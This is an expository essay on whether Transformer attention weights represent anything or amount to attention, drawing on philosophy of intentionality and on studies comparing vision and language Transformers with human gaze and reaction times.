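Informational theories start from the sense in which smoke means fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so if, under suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. Others require only that the state makes it more likely.

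Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models pass such tests. Their hypothesis is about activations, the temporary states a network computes for each input, rather than learned parameters. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a Transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes, small separate classifiers, to work out from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

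Attention weights are temporary states too, and they can pass the looser test. Suppose that in 100 sentences with two possible names, the pronoun head gives its largest weight to the correct name 90 times. If each name was equally likely beforehand, knowing which name has the largest weight raises the probability of that name from 50 to 90 per cent. The weight doesn't make that name certain, so it fails Dretske's test.

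Passing the looser test shows little, because the same weight also carries information about the query, the keys and perhaps which name came first, and the test doesn't determine which of these the weight is about. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, notes that theories that model representation on the way smoke indicates fire have had great difficulty explaining misrepresentation. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with a frog whose neurons respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the response is about whatever causes it, it is about flies-or-bees, and the frog never makes a mistake. Similarly, if a head usually selects the right name but sometimes just the nearest one, its weights would be about right-or-nearest names, and selecting the nearest name would not count as a mistake.

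Millière and Buckner therefore add a condition about use. The system must rely on the information, and changing the state should change the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state is supposed to be about. Goldstein and Levinstein explain why this matters for probes. A probe could recover the list of moves from Othello-GPT's activations, apply rules of Othello learned during its own training, and so compute a board that the model itself did not represent. Li and colleagues addressed this worry by editing the activations for a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

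The use condition can't by itself distinguish a state that represents something from one that determines where other representations go. A weight affects the output because the head multiplies by it. The effect might even be intelligible, if moving the 0.7 from "Darwin" to "Wallace" made the model continue as though Wallace had wanted the advice. But a postal worker who puts a letter in the wrong slot also changes who learns what, in a way that makes sense given the letter's contents, even though the slots are not about what the letters say.

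### Structure

On structural theories, a representation mirrors the relations among the things it represents, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, a few examples matching names of reddish colours to numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then work out suitable codes for blues. It also gave sensible answers when Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, which made memorised pairs of names and codes useless. Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama 2's activations for place names encode the places' locations accurately enough for a simple probe to reproduce a recognisable map of the world.

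These results concern the vectors at tokens. For attention weights, each head produces a table with a row for every token, and the largest entries may link each pronoun to a name. The table could therefore mirror the pattern of reference in a text, but it doesn't mirror anything about the people referred to. The relation between two vectors for places can correspond to a distance in miles, but nothing in the table corresponds to how far apart Darwin and Wallace were when the letter was sent.

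Millière and Buckner point out that structural correspondences are easy to find almost anywhere, so a correspondence matters only if the system's success depends on it. Attention weights meet this condition less easily than the vectors, which later layers use directly. In the standard design, later layers receive only the blended values, so they can't compare the table's rows or even look up whether the weight on "Darwin" was 0.7 or 0.4. They have to rely on whatever traces that weight left in the vector at "he".

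This doesn't make every vector a good representation. Later research suggests that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent model of the board. But its success depends on states that correspond to squares, and a table of attention weights can't play that role because it is gone by the next layer.

### Function and error

Teleological theories explain error in terms of a state's function. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies. The function of these states is therefore to respond to such objects, and a state is in error if it occurs when no such object is present.

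Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can play the role of natural selection by keeping parameter settings that reduce prediction error. Gradient descent doesn't try changes at random as mutation does, but they see no reason why this should matter, because both processes clearly define a goal and normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. The argument applies to the query and key matrices as much as to anything else in the network, so attention weights can have functions, though it is less clear which ones.

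The pronoun head's function could be to mark the word that a pronoun refers back to, or to bring useful information to the pronoun's position. A head that does one usually does the other, but not always. In "Darwin stayed indoors because it was raining", "it" doesn't refer to anything, but the head's weights still have to add up to one. If the head's function is to mark the right word, it must fail here, but if its function is to bring useful information, it does no harm as long as the values it delivers have little effect. Similarly, if the vector at "Wallace" already contains the relevant facts about Darwin, a large weight on "Wallace" would mark the wrong name but deliver the right information. Next-token training adjusts the head only according to the resulting prediction, so it wouldn't correct the head in either case.

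This favours the view that attention weights route information, but doesn't prove it. If a head survived training mainly because it marked the right words, marking them might be its function, even if the head sometimes helped in other ways.

Millière and Buckner describe a test for misrepresentation that one could adapt to this case. Suppose a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe classifies the model's internal state as plural. If it does, they shift the state towards singular without changing anything else. If the model then produces the right verb, this is some evidence that the mistake came from a state misrepresenting the subject's number. The test also requires a theory of what the state ought to track. Without one, the state could be a "mere causal mediator", which has effects but can't be incorrect.

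Suppose the model gives "Wallace" a weight of 0.7 and continues as though Wallace had wanted the advice. Moving the weight to "Darwin" might well correct the continuation. But the weights depend on the query, so changing the query could correct it too. If the mistake was that the query specified the person who received the letter, then 0.7 on "Wallace" was the right result for that query.

One could object that an argument's conclusion also follows from its premises and can still be false. The pairing of "he" with "Wallace" is also not in the query or any single key, and first appears when the head compares them. So there is a modest case that a specialised head's weights represent which words refer to the same thing, and that they can get this wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that conditions on representation come in degrees, and that even Roomba robot vacuums may partly meet some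 of them. A pronoun head's weights perhaps meet them to about the same degree. If the weights represent anything, it is a link between words. The case also depends on the head being specialised, which most rows of attention weights give no reason to assume.

### Original and derived intentionality

John Searle would consider all of this irrelevant. He distinguished the aboutness a state has in itself from the aboutness it gets from people who interpret it. The words in a book are about Darwin because people use them that way, but a reader's thought is about Darwin without anyone having to interpret it. In 1980 Searle argued that manipulating symbols by formal rules can never be enough for the first kind of aboutness, using the example of a person who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding any Chinese.

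His distinction is a useful warning about pictures of attention weights, which often show a line from a pronoun to a name. Readers immediately take the line to show what the pronoun refers to, though that meaning may come entirely from them.

Stevan Harnad called a related worry the symbol grounding problem. He asked how the meaning of symbols could be intrinsic to a system rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language only goes from one unknown word to another. Replacing symbols with vectors doesn't obviously help. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes this point by quoting Mollo and Millière on "the merry-go-round of representations".

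Bender and Koller illustrate the problem with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who use it. When one of them describes a newly invented catapult, the octopus has nothing to connect the word with. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus can represent, but the answer matters little for pronouns. The octopus could correctly link "it" to "catapult" in "I built a catapult and it works" without any idea of what a catapult is. An attention head that resolves pronouns well is therefore no evidence that the model has connected words to anything outside language.

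Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that Transformers can't be morally responsible because they can't make commitments. To make a commitment, an agent must have intrinsic intentionality, meaning that its states mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that Transformers meet neither condition. Their training rewards them for capturing regularities in language, not for truth. They also produce each token by sampling from probabilities, and Keshet argues that random selection doesn't make a model the author of its output. A model may argue in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two positions or treat either as binding.

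The argument makes intentionality a requirement for commitment, not the other way round. Even if Keshet is right that Transformers commit themselves to nothing, their states could still be about something. A dog can watch a squirrel without committing itself to anything. The point about sampling doesn't affect attention weights either, because the network computes them before the system draws a token.

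Keshet therefore needs separate reasons to deny that Transformers have intrinsic intentionality. The appeal to the training objective is weak because it infers what a trained system contains from what training rewarded, a form of the redescription fallacy. Natural selection rewarded toads only for leaving descendants, yet they have states that respond to small moving objects. Keshet also argues that models with image or sound input remain ungrounded, since they often ignore that input and describe things that aren't there. But people also sometimes see what they expect to see, so these errors show only that the models' connection to their input is unreliable, not that it is absent.

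The remaining reason is the contrast between a person and a thermometer. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but Keshet says a thermometer that displays 22°C in a cold room is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Teleological theorists would reject this contrast because they explain being mistaken as a kind of malfunction. Millière and Buckner likewise describe misrepresentation as a failure in gathering or using information. For teleological theorists, a thermometer differs from a toad mainly because the thermometer's function comes from its designers.

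Keshet replies to functional theories that having the right organisation doesn't show that a system's states are meaningful for the system. This is a fair objection, and anyone who credits a model with original intentionality has to answer it. But Keshet remains neutral about what intrinsic intentionality consists in and allows that it may be physical. So the fact that a Transformer is a mechanism for turning inputs into outputs doesn't show that it lacks the right kind of physical process. The argument is a good reason to ask for more evidence of intentionality, but it doesn't prove that no such evidence exists.

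### Whether training can connect a model with the world

One reply to the grounding problem is that a causal chain connects a model to the things its text describes. Cats cause people to write about cats, and this text causes the model to develop certain activations. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing something doesn't always require being caused by it. A falling barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, because a drop in air pressure causes both. They also suggest that a capable model could form hypotheses about what produced its text, as scientists do about things too small to see. Shai and colleagues trained Transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and found that the models' activations encoded probabilities for those states in a geometrical arrangement that theory predicts. This is good evidence that a model can represent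 a source it has never observed, though the source in this case was an artificial process.

Other philosophers appeal to Saul Kripke's account of names, on which people can refer to someone they know almost nothing about because their use of the name belongs to a historical chain that leads back to that person. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models might belong to such chains too. The main difficulty, Millière and Buckner report, is that Kripke required speakers to intend to use the name as the people they learned it from did, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers reply that a model's design can stand in for this intention, and others that mechanical repetition is enough.

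Even if they are right, this gives the word a referent but not the attention weight. The name "Darwin" in a prompt already refers to Darwin because the user wrote it. A weight on that name is like a bookmark in a biography of Darwin, which marks a page about him but is not itself about him.

The most developed reply is about the model's internal states. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five senses of grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. They argue that the grounding problem is about referential grounding, which connects a state to the thing it stands for. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) contrasts this with relational grounding, which concerns how representations relate to one another. The links a pronoun head makes between words would at best contribute to relational grounding.

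Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state is referentially grounded only if it has the right causal and informational relations to the world and a history that gives it the function of carrying that information. The training text supplies the relations, because people's dealings with the world shaped it. Next-token prediction doesn't seem to supply the function, since a model succeeds at it by matching the text, whether or not the text is true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) describes Mollo and Millière as sympathetic to this doubt about models that have had no further training. They argue that fine-tuning on human preferences can supply the function. If people favour accurate answers, training preserves internal states partly because they help the model get facts right, and those states thereby acquire a function that involves the world. Mollo and Millière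 also suggest that a model may gain such functions from material in its prompt.

This conclusion is limited. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* emphasises that Mollo and Millière take no position on whether models understand language or have any mental properties. The conclusion also implies, as Millière and Buckner acknowledge, that adding cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent the world, because that depends on whether its learning history selected for doing so.

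Human raters can reward only what seems accurate to them. If they can't check an answer, they will favour one that sounds right, and the internal states behind it may have the function of producing convincing answers. The case that those states have a function involving the world would be much stronger if the raters looked up the facts. Whether a model's states are grounded therefore depends on the details of its training, and two models with the same architecture could differ.

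### The weights or the states they connect

Fine-tuning on human preferences can also adjust the matrices that heads use to compute queries and keys. If raters mark down an answer that says Wallace wanted the advice, training may change the pronoun head. One might conclude that the head's weights acquire a function that involves the world in the same way the vectors' function does.

But a toad's heart also helped its ancestors catch flies, and it isn't about flies. The toad's visual state is different because it occurs when a small moving object is present and guides the toad's behaviour towards that object. If we replace "Darwin" with "Newton", the pronoun head can keep its weight of 0.7 on that name, while the vector there changes and alters what the model then writes about the man. The weight depends on which word is relevant rather than on who is being discussed, so if anything in the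 model is about Darwin, it is the vector or some larger pattern of vectors.

So directedness, if there is any, belongs mainly to the states that the weights connect, though the weights help determine what those states are about. Before any attention head has operated, the vector at "he" contains nothing that favours one man over the other. After a head has added content from the name, the vector may be about Darwin in particular. Similarly, the angle of your neck helps determine what you see but doesn't represent any of it.

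If attention weights are not about anything, that is no objection to calling the weighting attention. On Husserl's account, attention is a change in an act that already has an object, not a further act with its own object. Similarly, in Reynolds and Heeger's model of the visual cortex, when attention triples a neuron's gain, the neuron's response may represent the stimulus, but the factor of 3 does not. Showing only that attention weights are about nothing therefore does not distinguish them from the gain in a monkey's brain.

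Husserl's account requires that the states being weighted are directed, which for him means that they are conscious experiences. Evidence that a vector represents Darwin is far from enough to show this. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires. It would take a further argument to show that a model with a vector about Darwin has anyone in mind, as a reader thinking of Darwin does, or that there is a subject there at all.

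The distinction between weights and states also affects what could do the attending. A single head can't meet Husserl's condition by itself, because it receives its vectors from elsewhere and only weights and blends them. One pass through the network contains both states that could be about Darwin and a process that favours some of them over others. The model as it generates text also has both, and it can return to Darwin over many sentences, as a person keeping him in mind would.

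## Comparisons with human attention

Theories of attention disagree about what a machine would need in order to attend. Another approach is to compare what a model and a person select from the same picture or text. Most of this research uses vision Transformers, whose tokens are square patches of an image. Many also have a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image but collects information from the patches. The network classifies the image from that token's final vector.

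In *Self-attention in Vision Transformers Performs Perceptual Grouping, Not Attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue that "attention" is a misnomer for what vision Transformers compute. They argue that the attention operation groups similar parts of an image together, and that a network in which information flows in only one direction can't have top-down attention.

### Grouping by similarity

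Their argument about grouping starts from relaxation labelling, a method for interpreting ambiguous images that Zucker applied to grouping in 1978. Suppose a program has to label each small piece of an image as cat or shadow. It assigns each piece a provisional confidence for each label, then repeatedly adjusts these confidences according to how compatible they are with the labels of neighbouring pieces, until the labels are consistent. A piece whose label is uncertain ends up labelled cat if the pieces around it are labelled cat with high confidence.

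Mehrani and Tsotsos interpret the attention operation in the same way. They treat a patch's vector as its provisional label and the dot product of query and key as a measure of compatibility, with each layer moving the vector towards those of compatible patches. The match is only partial because the attention operation compares places at a single level of abstraction and lacks the vertical processes in Zucker's framework, which compare different levels at the same place. The attention operation also makes one adjustment per layer instead of repeating until the labels settle.

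A self-attention layer might receive three patches described by their redness and blueness as (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1). Suppose it uses these vectors as queries, keys and values, and multiplies the scores by 4 so that the weights are fairly sharp. The outputs are then about (0.93, 0.07), (0.87, 0.13) and (0.05, 0.95). The two reddish patches have become more alike, and the blue one has hardly changed. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century described a similar tendency in people, who see a row of red dots among blue ones as a unit. They thought this grouping happened automatically, before attention.

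To test for grouping, Mehrani and Tsotsos made images with four rows of simple figures. The rows alternated between two groups that differed in one feature, such as hue, size or orientation. There were three sets of 600 images. In one set, each figure fitted inside a single patch of the standard vision Transformer (ViT), in another it was centred on a patch but larger, and in the last the figures ignored the patch grid. The outputs of the attention operation are long vectors, so each entry gives a separate map of the image. For each map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they calculated

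grouping index = |A₁ − A₂| / (A₁ + A₂)

figure-background ratio = the larger of A₁/A_b and A₂/A_b

where A₁ and A₂ are the average values over the two groups of figures and A_b is the average over the background. If the averages are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, the grouping index is 0.5 and the ratio is 2.

Across eleven versions of five models, the mean grouping index was clearly above zero in nearly every layer, and in ViT it was above 0.2 throughout. The ratio usually fell in later layers, so figures and background became harder to tell apart. In DeiT, grouping was similar on all three sets of images, so the position and size of the figures had little effect.

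The grouping index is weaker evidence than it looks. It can't be negative, so a mean above zero is easy to get. A simple filter that responds to red would also score close to 1 on red and blue figures without comparing any patches. ViT's highest index was for hue in the first layer, where the patches contain little except their own colours and shapes. The two groups differed in the operation's output, but they may have differed just as much in its input. The claim that the operation itself does the grouping therefore depends mostly on the formula.

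### Finding the odd one out

A network could both group patches and attend, so Mehrani and Tsotsos ran a second experiment on bottom-up attention. People notice a red disc among green ones almost immediately. To test whether the networks do anything similar, the researchers averaged the entries of each layer's output into one salience map and simulated a viewer who looks at its highest point. If the odd item wasn't at that point, the simulation masked the point and moved to the next highest.

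Mehrani and Tsotsos used 2,514 artificial images, each with 49 shapes in a grid, one of which had a different colour, orientation or size. Guessing would find the odd shape in ViT's maps 6 per cent of the time within 15 looks and 40 per cent within 100. Most of ViT's layers did worse than guessing, and most of the other models did no better than chance. Odd colours were easiest to find. The maps improved when Mehrani and Tsotsos made them from the patches' vectors after the network had added the attention operation's output to them. These maps did about as well as convolutional networks, an older design with no attention operation.

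They also used 2,001 photographs, each showing similar objects and one odd object. They divided the highest salience on the odd object by the highest salience on the others, so a ratio above 1 means that the odd object stands out. The best earlier salience model reached 1.4.

| Model | Grouping index | Figures against background | Odd object in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (1 version) | Above 0.2 in every layer | Ratio highest in the first layer, then falls steeply but stays above 1 | Below 1 in every layer |
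| DeiT (3 versions) | Slightly better than ViT | Ratio falls in later layers; highest in the smallest version | Below 1 in every layer |
| BEiT (3 versions) | Weak in the first layer, then jumps | Ratio falls in later layers | Above 1 in later layers of two versions |
| Swin (2 versions) | Jumps in the second layer | Low ratio | Below 1 in every layer |
| CvT (2 versions) | Weak in the last layer | Low ratio | Below 1 in every layer |

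These results count against the assumption that the attention operation picks out what is conspicuous. But Mehrani and Tsotsos averaged the outputs and treated large values as a sign of importance, when an entry may be large just because a patch is green. A head could give most of its weight to the one red disc and the disc could still have a low average. They reasonably chose the outputs because these affect later layers, but this means they did not test where the attention weights were highest.

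In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers*, Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2025) examined the weights that the class token gives to the patches in networks trained with DINO, a method that trains a network without labels to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. One group of attention heads concentrated on the odd region in all five test images. In one image, this region was a square that differed from its surroundings only in the direction of its hatching, and a traditional salience model missed it.

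Five images are very few compared with 2,514. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that the earlier study used networks trained on labels, but one of its BEiT versions was trained without them. The two studies differ in training, measure and images, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. The safest conclusion is that some heads in some vision Transformers respond to conspicuous items, but the attention operation doesn't guarantee this response.

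### Top-down attention in a feed-forward network

Mehrani and Tsotsos also make an architectural argument that doesn't depend on either experiment. Each layer of a vision Transformer passes its results only to the next layer, so the network is feed-forward. Human vision also uses feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals to earlier ones. Mehrani and Tsotsos conclude that goals, motivations and biases can't affect a vision Transformer's processing, and that it could have at most bottom-up attention. They add that attention changes its focus over time, and that Transformers have no equivalent.

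This is largely right about the image classifiers they tested. The only input is a picture, so there is no way to ask the network to look for a clock. Yamamoto and colleagues reply that the class token provides a kind of top-down connection, because it sends queries to all the patches and receives a weighted sum of their values. By the later layers, its query reflects what the network has already extracted from the picture. But the class token starts from the same vector for every picture and is never given a new task, whereas people look at different things in a room depending on whether they have to count the chairs or guess who lives there.

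A language model can select inputs according to a goal, which is one meaning of "top-down" attention. The other meaning is signals that travel from later stages to earlier ones, and the argument that language models lack top-down attention because they have no backward connections confuses the two. In a brain they usually go together, because a person's goal isn't part of the image in the eye and has to come from somewhere else. A language model's instruction is part of its input, so it can direct what later attention heads select without any backward connections.

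The model's output also becomes part of its input. If it writes "the letter mentions two dates, and the later one is the deadline", those words can change what it retrieves next. Its focus can therefore change over time, although whether it can use this to recover from distraction is an empirical question.

Because of the causal mask, this feedback can't change how the model has already encoded the letter. To encode a passage again in light of what it has since worked out, the model would have to copy the passage into its answer. By contrast, someone who has been seeing a duck in an ambiguous drawing can suddenly see the same lines as a rabbit.

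The objection that a feed-forward design rules out selection by goals therefore depends on what is supposed to be attending. A single attention head has no goal except what happens to be in the vectors it receives. A single forward pass can respond to an instruction, but its late results can't correct its early ones. The objection fails for a model generating text, because the tokens it produces carry its conclusions back to its lower layers. So a feed-forward design doesn't rule out selection by goals, though this doesn't show that a model has any.

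### Giving weight to what is different

The grouping argument has its own problem, because a high score between a query and a key doesn't have to mean two patches are alike. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) examined 16 vision Transformers from six families, using the same odd-one-out photographs as Mehrani and Tsotsos. In each photograph, they chose one patch on the odd object and one on another object, then measured how much of each patch's weight went to objects of the same kind, objects of the other kind and the background.

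In most models, early layers favoured the same kind of object. Deeper layers gave more weight to the background and to different objects, as one would expect if the network were using the surroundings to interpret each patch. Pan and colleagues call this contextualization.

They then looked for the cause in the learned parameters. Before scaling, the score between patches with vectors xᵢ and xⱼ is xᵢᵀWqᵀWkxⱼ, where Wq and Wk are the matrices that produce queries and keys. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites this as a sum over pairs of directions:

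score = Σₙ (xᵢ · uₙ) σₙ (vₙ · xⱼ)

Each uₙ is a direction that matters for the query patch, vₙ is the matching direction for the key patch, and σₙ is the strength of the pair. If uₙ and vₙ are the same, patches give weight to patches that resemble them. If they are at right angles, patches give weight to patches that differ from them. Suppose there is one pair, with u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1) and σ = 2. A patch with the vector (1, 0) then has a score of 0 with itself and 2 with a patch at (0, 1). Without scaling, softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.12 for itself and 0.88 for the other patch.

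Pan and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of u and v, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, and averaged it with more weight on stronger pairs. The average was high in early layers and tended to fall in deeper ones, reaching zero in some middle layers, but in DINO, DeiT and the largest ViTs it rose again in the last few layers. SimMIM, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, also gave more weight to the same objects in its later layers, but this trend disappeared after further training on classification. The same operation can therefore favour similar or dissimilar patches, depending on what the network learned to do.

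Two other studies separate the sources of a high attention score in more detail. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) splits each patch's vector into position and content, since two patches may match because of where they are rather than what they show. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* applies a related analysis to language models and finds that high scores arise when query and key features align in a small number of learned directions.

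This is enough to reject the general claim that the attention operation groups by similarity. Mehrani and Tsotsos derived that claim from the dot product, but the dot product of a query and a key measures the similarity of the patches only if the query and key matrices transform the patches in much the same way. The claim still holds for many early layers.

The grouping measurements also hold, because they were made on outputs, while Pan and colleagues measured weights. Similar patches have similar queries, so they receive similar mixtures of information even when the information comes from elsewhere in the image. If every patch of a dog takes in information from the surrounding grass, the dog's patches all change in the same way and remain a group. Pan and colleagues weaken the claim about grouping but not the claim that the operation isn't attention, since giving weight to the background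 is no closer to attending than giving weight to something similar.

### Attention that spreads through an object

Some vision scientists think that people group the parts of an object by spreading attention through it from one point, so grouping and attention may not be alternatives. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) builds a model of this process from the features of vision Transformers and compares it with people's reaction times.

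Seventy-two participants kept their eyes on a dot in the centre of a photograph and judged whether a second dot was on the same object or a different one. They were right 90 per cent of the time. They answered faster when both dots were on the same object, and faster still when those dots were closer together. Distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. One would expect these results if attention starts at the central dot and takes time to travel through the object.

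The model starts from the patch under the central dot. At each step it adds connected patches whose features are similar enough, on average, to the region it has covered, and it gradually lowers the similarity threshold. The number of steps it needs to reach the second dot is the predicted reaction time. The best version used features from DINOv2, a later form of DINO, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.252 with people's average times over 1,020 trials. Versions with features from convolutional networks had correlations of 0.116 and 0.103.

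People's reaction times are noisy, so a correlation of 0.252 is less low than it sounds. When Adeli and colleagues later divided the participants into random halves, the two halves' average times had a correlation of only 0.42. The model also made the systematic mistake of predicting that distance would matter when the dots were on different objects, although for people it hardly did.

The word "attention" in the title could mislead, because the model doesn't use attention weights. Those compare one patch's query with another patch's key, while the model compares queries with queries, keys with keys or values with values. Adeli and colleagues added the spreading as a separate procedure. The result shows that Transformers learn features useful for modelling how attention spreads, but it doesn't show that anything spreads inside a Transformer.

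In a newer study, *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) dropped the spreading procedure. They trained a small additional network to predict reaction times from the features of the two patches under the dots, and tested it on trials not used in training. They divided each correlation by the limit of 0.42, so a score of 1 means a model predicts people's reaction times as well as the noise allows.

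| Source of the features | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 Transformer | Without labels | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 Transformer | Without labels | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 convolutional network | By imitating a Transformer | 0.76 |
| Original DINO Transformer | Without labels | 0.71 |
| Two Transformers | With labels | 0.59 each |
| Two convolutional networks | With labels | 0.56 and 0.47 |

The DINOv3 version also reproduced the pattern that the earlier model got wrong, in which distance had an effect only when the dots were on the same object. But unlike the spreading model, it learned from human reaction times, so its success is weaker evidence of how people produce those times.

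To find out which property of the features mattered, Adeli and colleagues further trained the two Transformers that had learned from labels to reproduce DINOv3's table of similarities between every pair of patches. Their scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Training the same networks to reproduce only DINOv3's class token did not improve the scores. The resemblance to people therefore depends on how similar the patches' vectors are to one another. Attention may help a network learn those similarities, but the convolutional network has them without using attention.

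### Where people look

Eye-tracking allows a more direct comparison with attention weights. Yamamoto and colleagues used recordings of 104 people watching a 77-second video of short scenes with human characters. They trained 36 vision Transformers, half with DINO and half with labels, and gave them the same video one frame at a time. For each head, they treated the patch with the class token's highest weight as the gaze point. They then calculated how far each person's and each head's gaze was from the typical human gaze pattern.

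The heads of the 12-layer DINO networks were the only group of heads that did not differ significantly from typically developing adults (p = 0.10). Heads from networks trained with labels were much further from the adults, as was a traditional salience model based on features such as colour, contrast and motion. Three recent models trained directly on human gaze were also close to the adults.

The comparison favors the Transformers because it used only the five best heads in each network. A 12-layer network had 72 heads, and one would expect a few of them to resemble people more than the rest. A nonsignificant difference also doesn't show that the two groups are the same. But a second set of recordings, from 63 adults who watched film clips, suggests that the resemblance wasn't due to chance. For drama, the heads' distances from human gaze in the two sets correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. This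 shows that heads close to human gaze in one set of videos were also close to it in the other, but it doesn't measure how well the heads match people. The agreement between the two sets was weaker for cartoons and weakest for nature films.

In a selection of scenes, the best heads' attention was on faces for a median of 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for typical adults. In a six-second scene of two boys talking, adults switched between the boys four times, while the heads' attention stayed mostly on one of them. The networks received still frames, which don't show the movements people use to tell whose turn it is to speak.

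Of the 144 heads in the layers that Yamamoto and colleagues analysed, 24 concentrated on faces and similar focal points, while 92 covered whole figures and 28 favoured the background. The claim that the network's attention matches where people look is therefore true of about a sixth of these heads. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues report in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* that maps of the class token's weights often contain spurious activations, because the token summarises the whole image.

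*Vision Transformer attention alignment with human visual perception in aesthetic object evaluation* (Carrasco, González-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports similar variety with simpler pictures. Thirty people looked at ten woven bags and ten ginger jars for ten seconds each. The researchers compared their gaze with the 12 heads in the last layer of a DINO network. One head matched people's gaze most closely on all four measures of similarity, but its lead was statistically significant on only two, and two other heads clearly differed from people's gaze. The match also depended on how much the researchers blurred the gaze data. People looked mostly near the middle of the objects, after a red dot had drawn their eyes to the centre of the screen, so a fixed spot in the middle of every picture would also match their gaze to some extent.

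Human-like weights aren't always the most useful. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) tested a system that classifies images by processing a series of small regions. The system did better with regions selected using DINO's weights than with regions selected by a model trained on human gaze, although it also used more of the image with DINO's weights.

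Reading is closer to what language models do. In *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had people read a passage with a question in mind and measured how long they spent on each word. The attention weights of Transformers trained on the same task predicted these times. In its assessment of the published article, the journal eLife describes the fit as "statistically reliable", which means it is unlikely to be due to chance but is not necessarily close.

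Simple properties of words, such as their length, affect reading time, so attention weights should be compared with established models of reading as well as with chance. *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns To Task-specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022) used classical cognitive models as the standard when comparing attention weights with the gaze of people reading to judge sentiment or identify relations. *Interpreting Attention Models With Human Visual Attention In Machine Reading Comprehension* tracked the gaze of 23 people who read film plots and answered questions. Among older kinds of network, those whose weights were more like human gaze answered better. This did not hold for the Transformer XLNet, which had the best results of all, so a model can evidently answer questions well without weights that resemble human gaze.

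### From pattern to process

The convolutional network in Adeli and colleagues' 2026 study has no attention operation, yet it predicted human reaction times better than the original DINO Transformer. In Yamamoto and colleagues' study, the networks trained with DINO and those trained with labels had exactly the same architecture, but only the DINO-trained networks produced patterns that matched where people look. The attention operation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for these similarities to human behavior, so they can't be evidence that the operation itself is attention.

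The similarity may also come from the training images. Yamamoto and colleagues estimate that nearly half of the images in DINO's training set contain a human or animal face, and they speculate that this made faces especially informative for the network. People have many other reasons to look at faces, such as wanting to know what someone is feeling. If people and DINO both favour faces, it could simply be because faces are useful to both.

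Differences in pattern are just as hard to interpret. In the same study, autistic adults looked at the video differently from typical adults, and the best DINO heads were closer to the typical pattern than many of the autistic adults were. The autistic adults were still attending to the video, so similarity to typical gaze doesn't measure whether a person or model attends. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of human attention, since Posner's cueing experiments showed that people can attend to something without moving their eyes.

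A similarity between model and human attention is better evidence of a similar underlying process when it holds under new conditions, especially unusual ones. The three models trained on human gaze closely matched where people looked in films but failed to pick out the odd regions in the artificial images. They had learned where people look in films, but not what makes an odd shape stand out. The DINO heads did well on both tasks, which is modest evidence that their process resembles the human one. Their failure to switch between the two boys is less informative, because the still frames lacked the cues that people use.

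A good test for language models would keep the passage the same and change the question. If people then spent longer reading different words, and the attention weights moved to those words too, a shared response to the question would explain the match better than the length or rarity of the words. But even a perfect match would not show that the model uses those weights to find its answer, which could depend on another part of the network.

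## What interventions on attention heads show

Attending to something normally affects what a person does. A driver who attends to a red light brakes, while one who stares at it but is thinking about dinner may drive on. If a large attention weight is anything like attention, a model should rely on the item that receives it. Comparisons with human gaze can't show whether it does, so researchers intervene. They change a head's weights, delete input tokens or switch off whole heads (ablation), and then measure how the output changes.

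### The 2019 debate

By 2019, researchers often explained a model's output by highlighting the words the model had weighted most heavily. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether those words were responsible for the output. Most of their models were recurrent networks rather than Transformers. These networks processed a text word by word in both directions, then used a single attention operation to combine the results and classify the text or answer a question about it.

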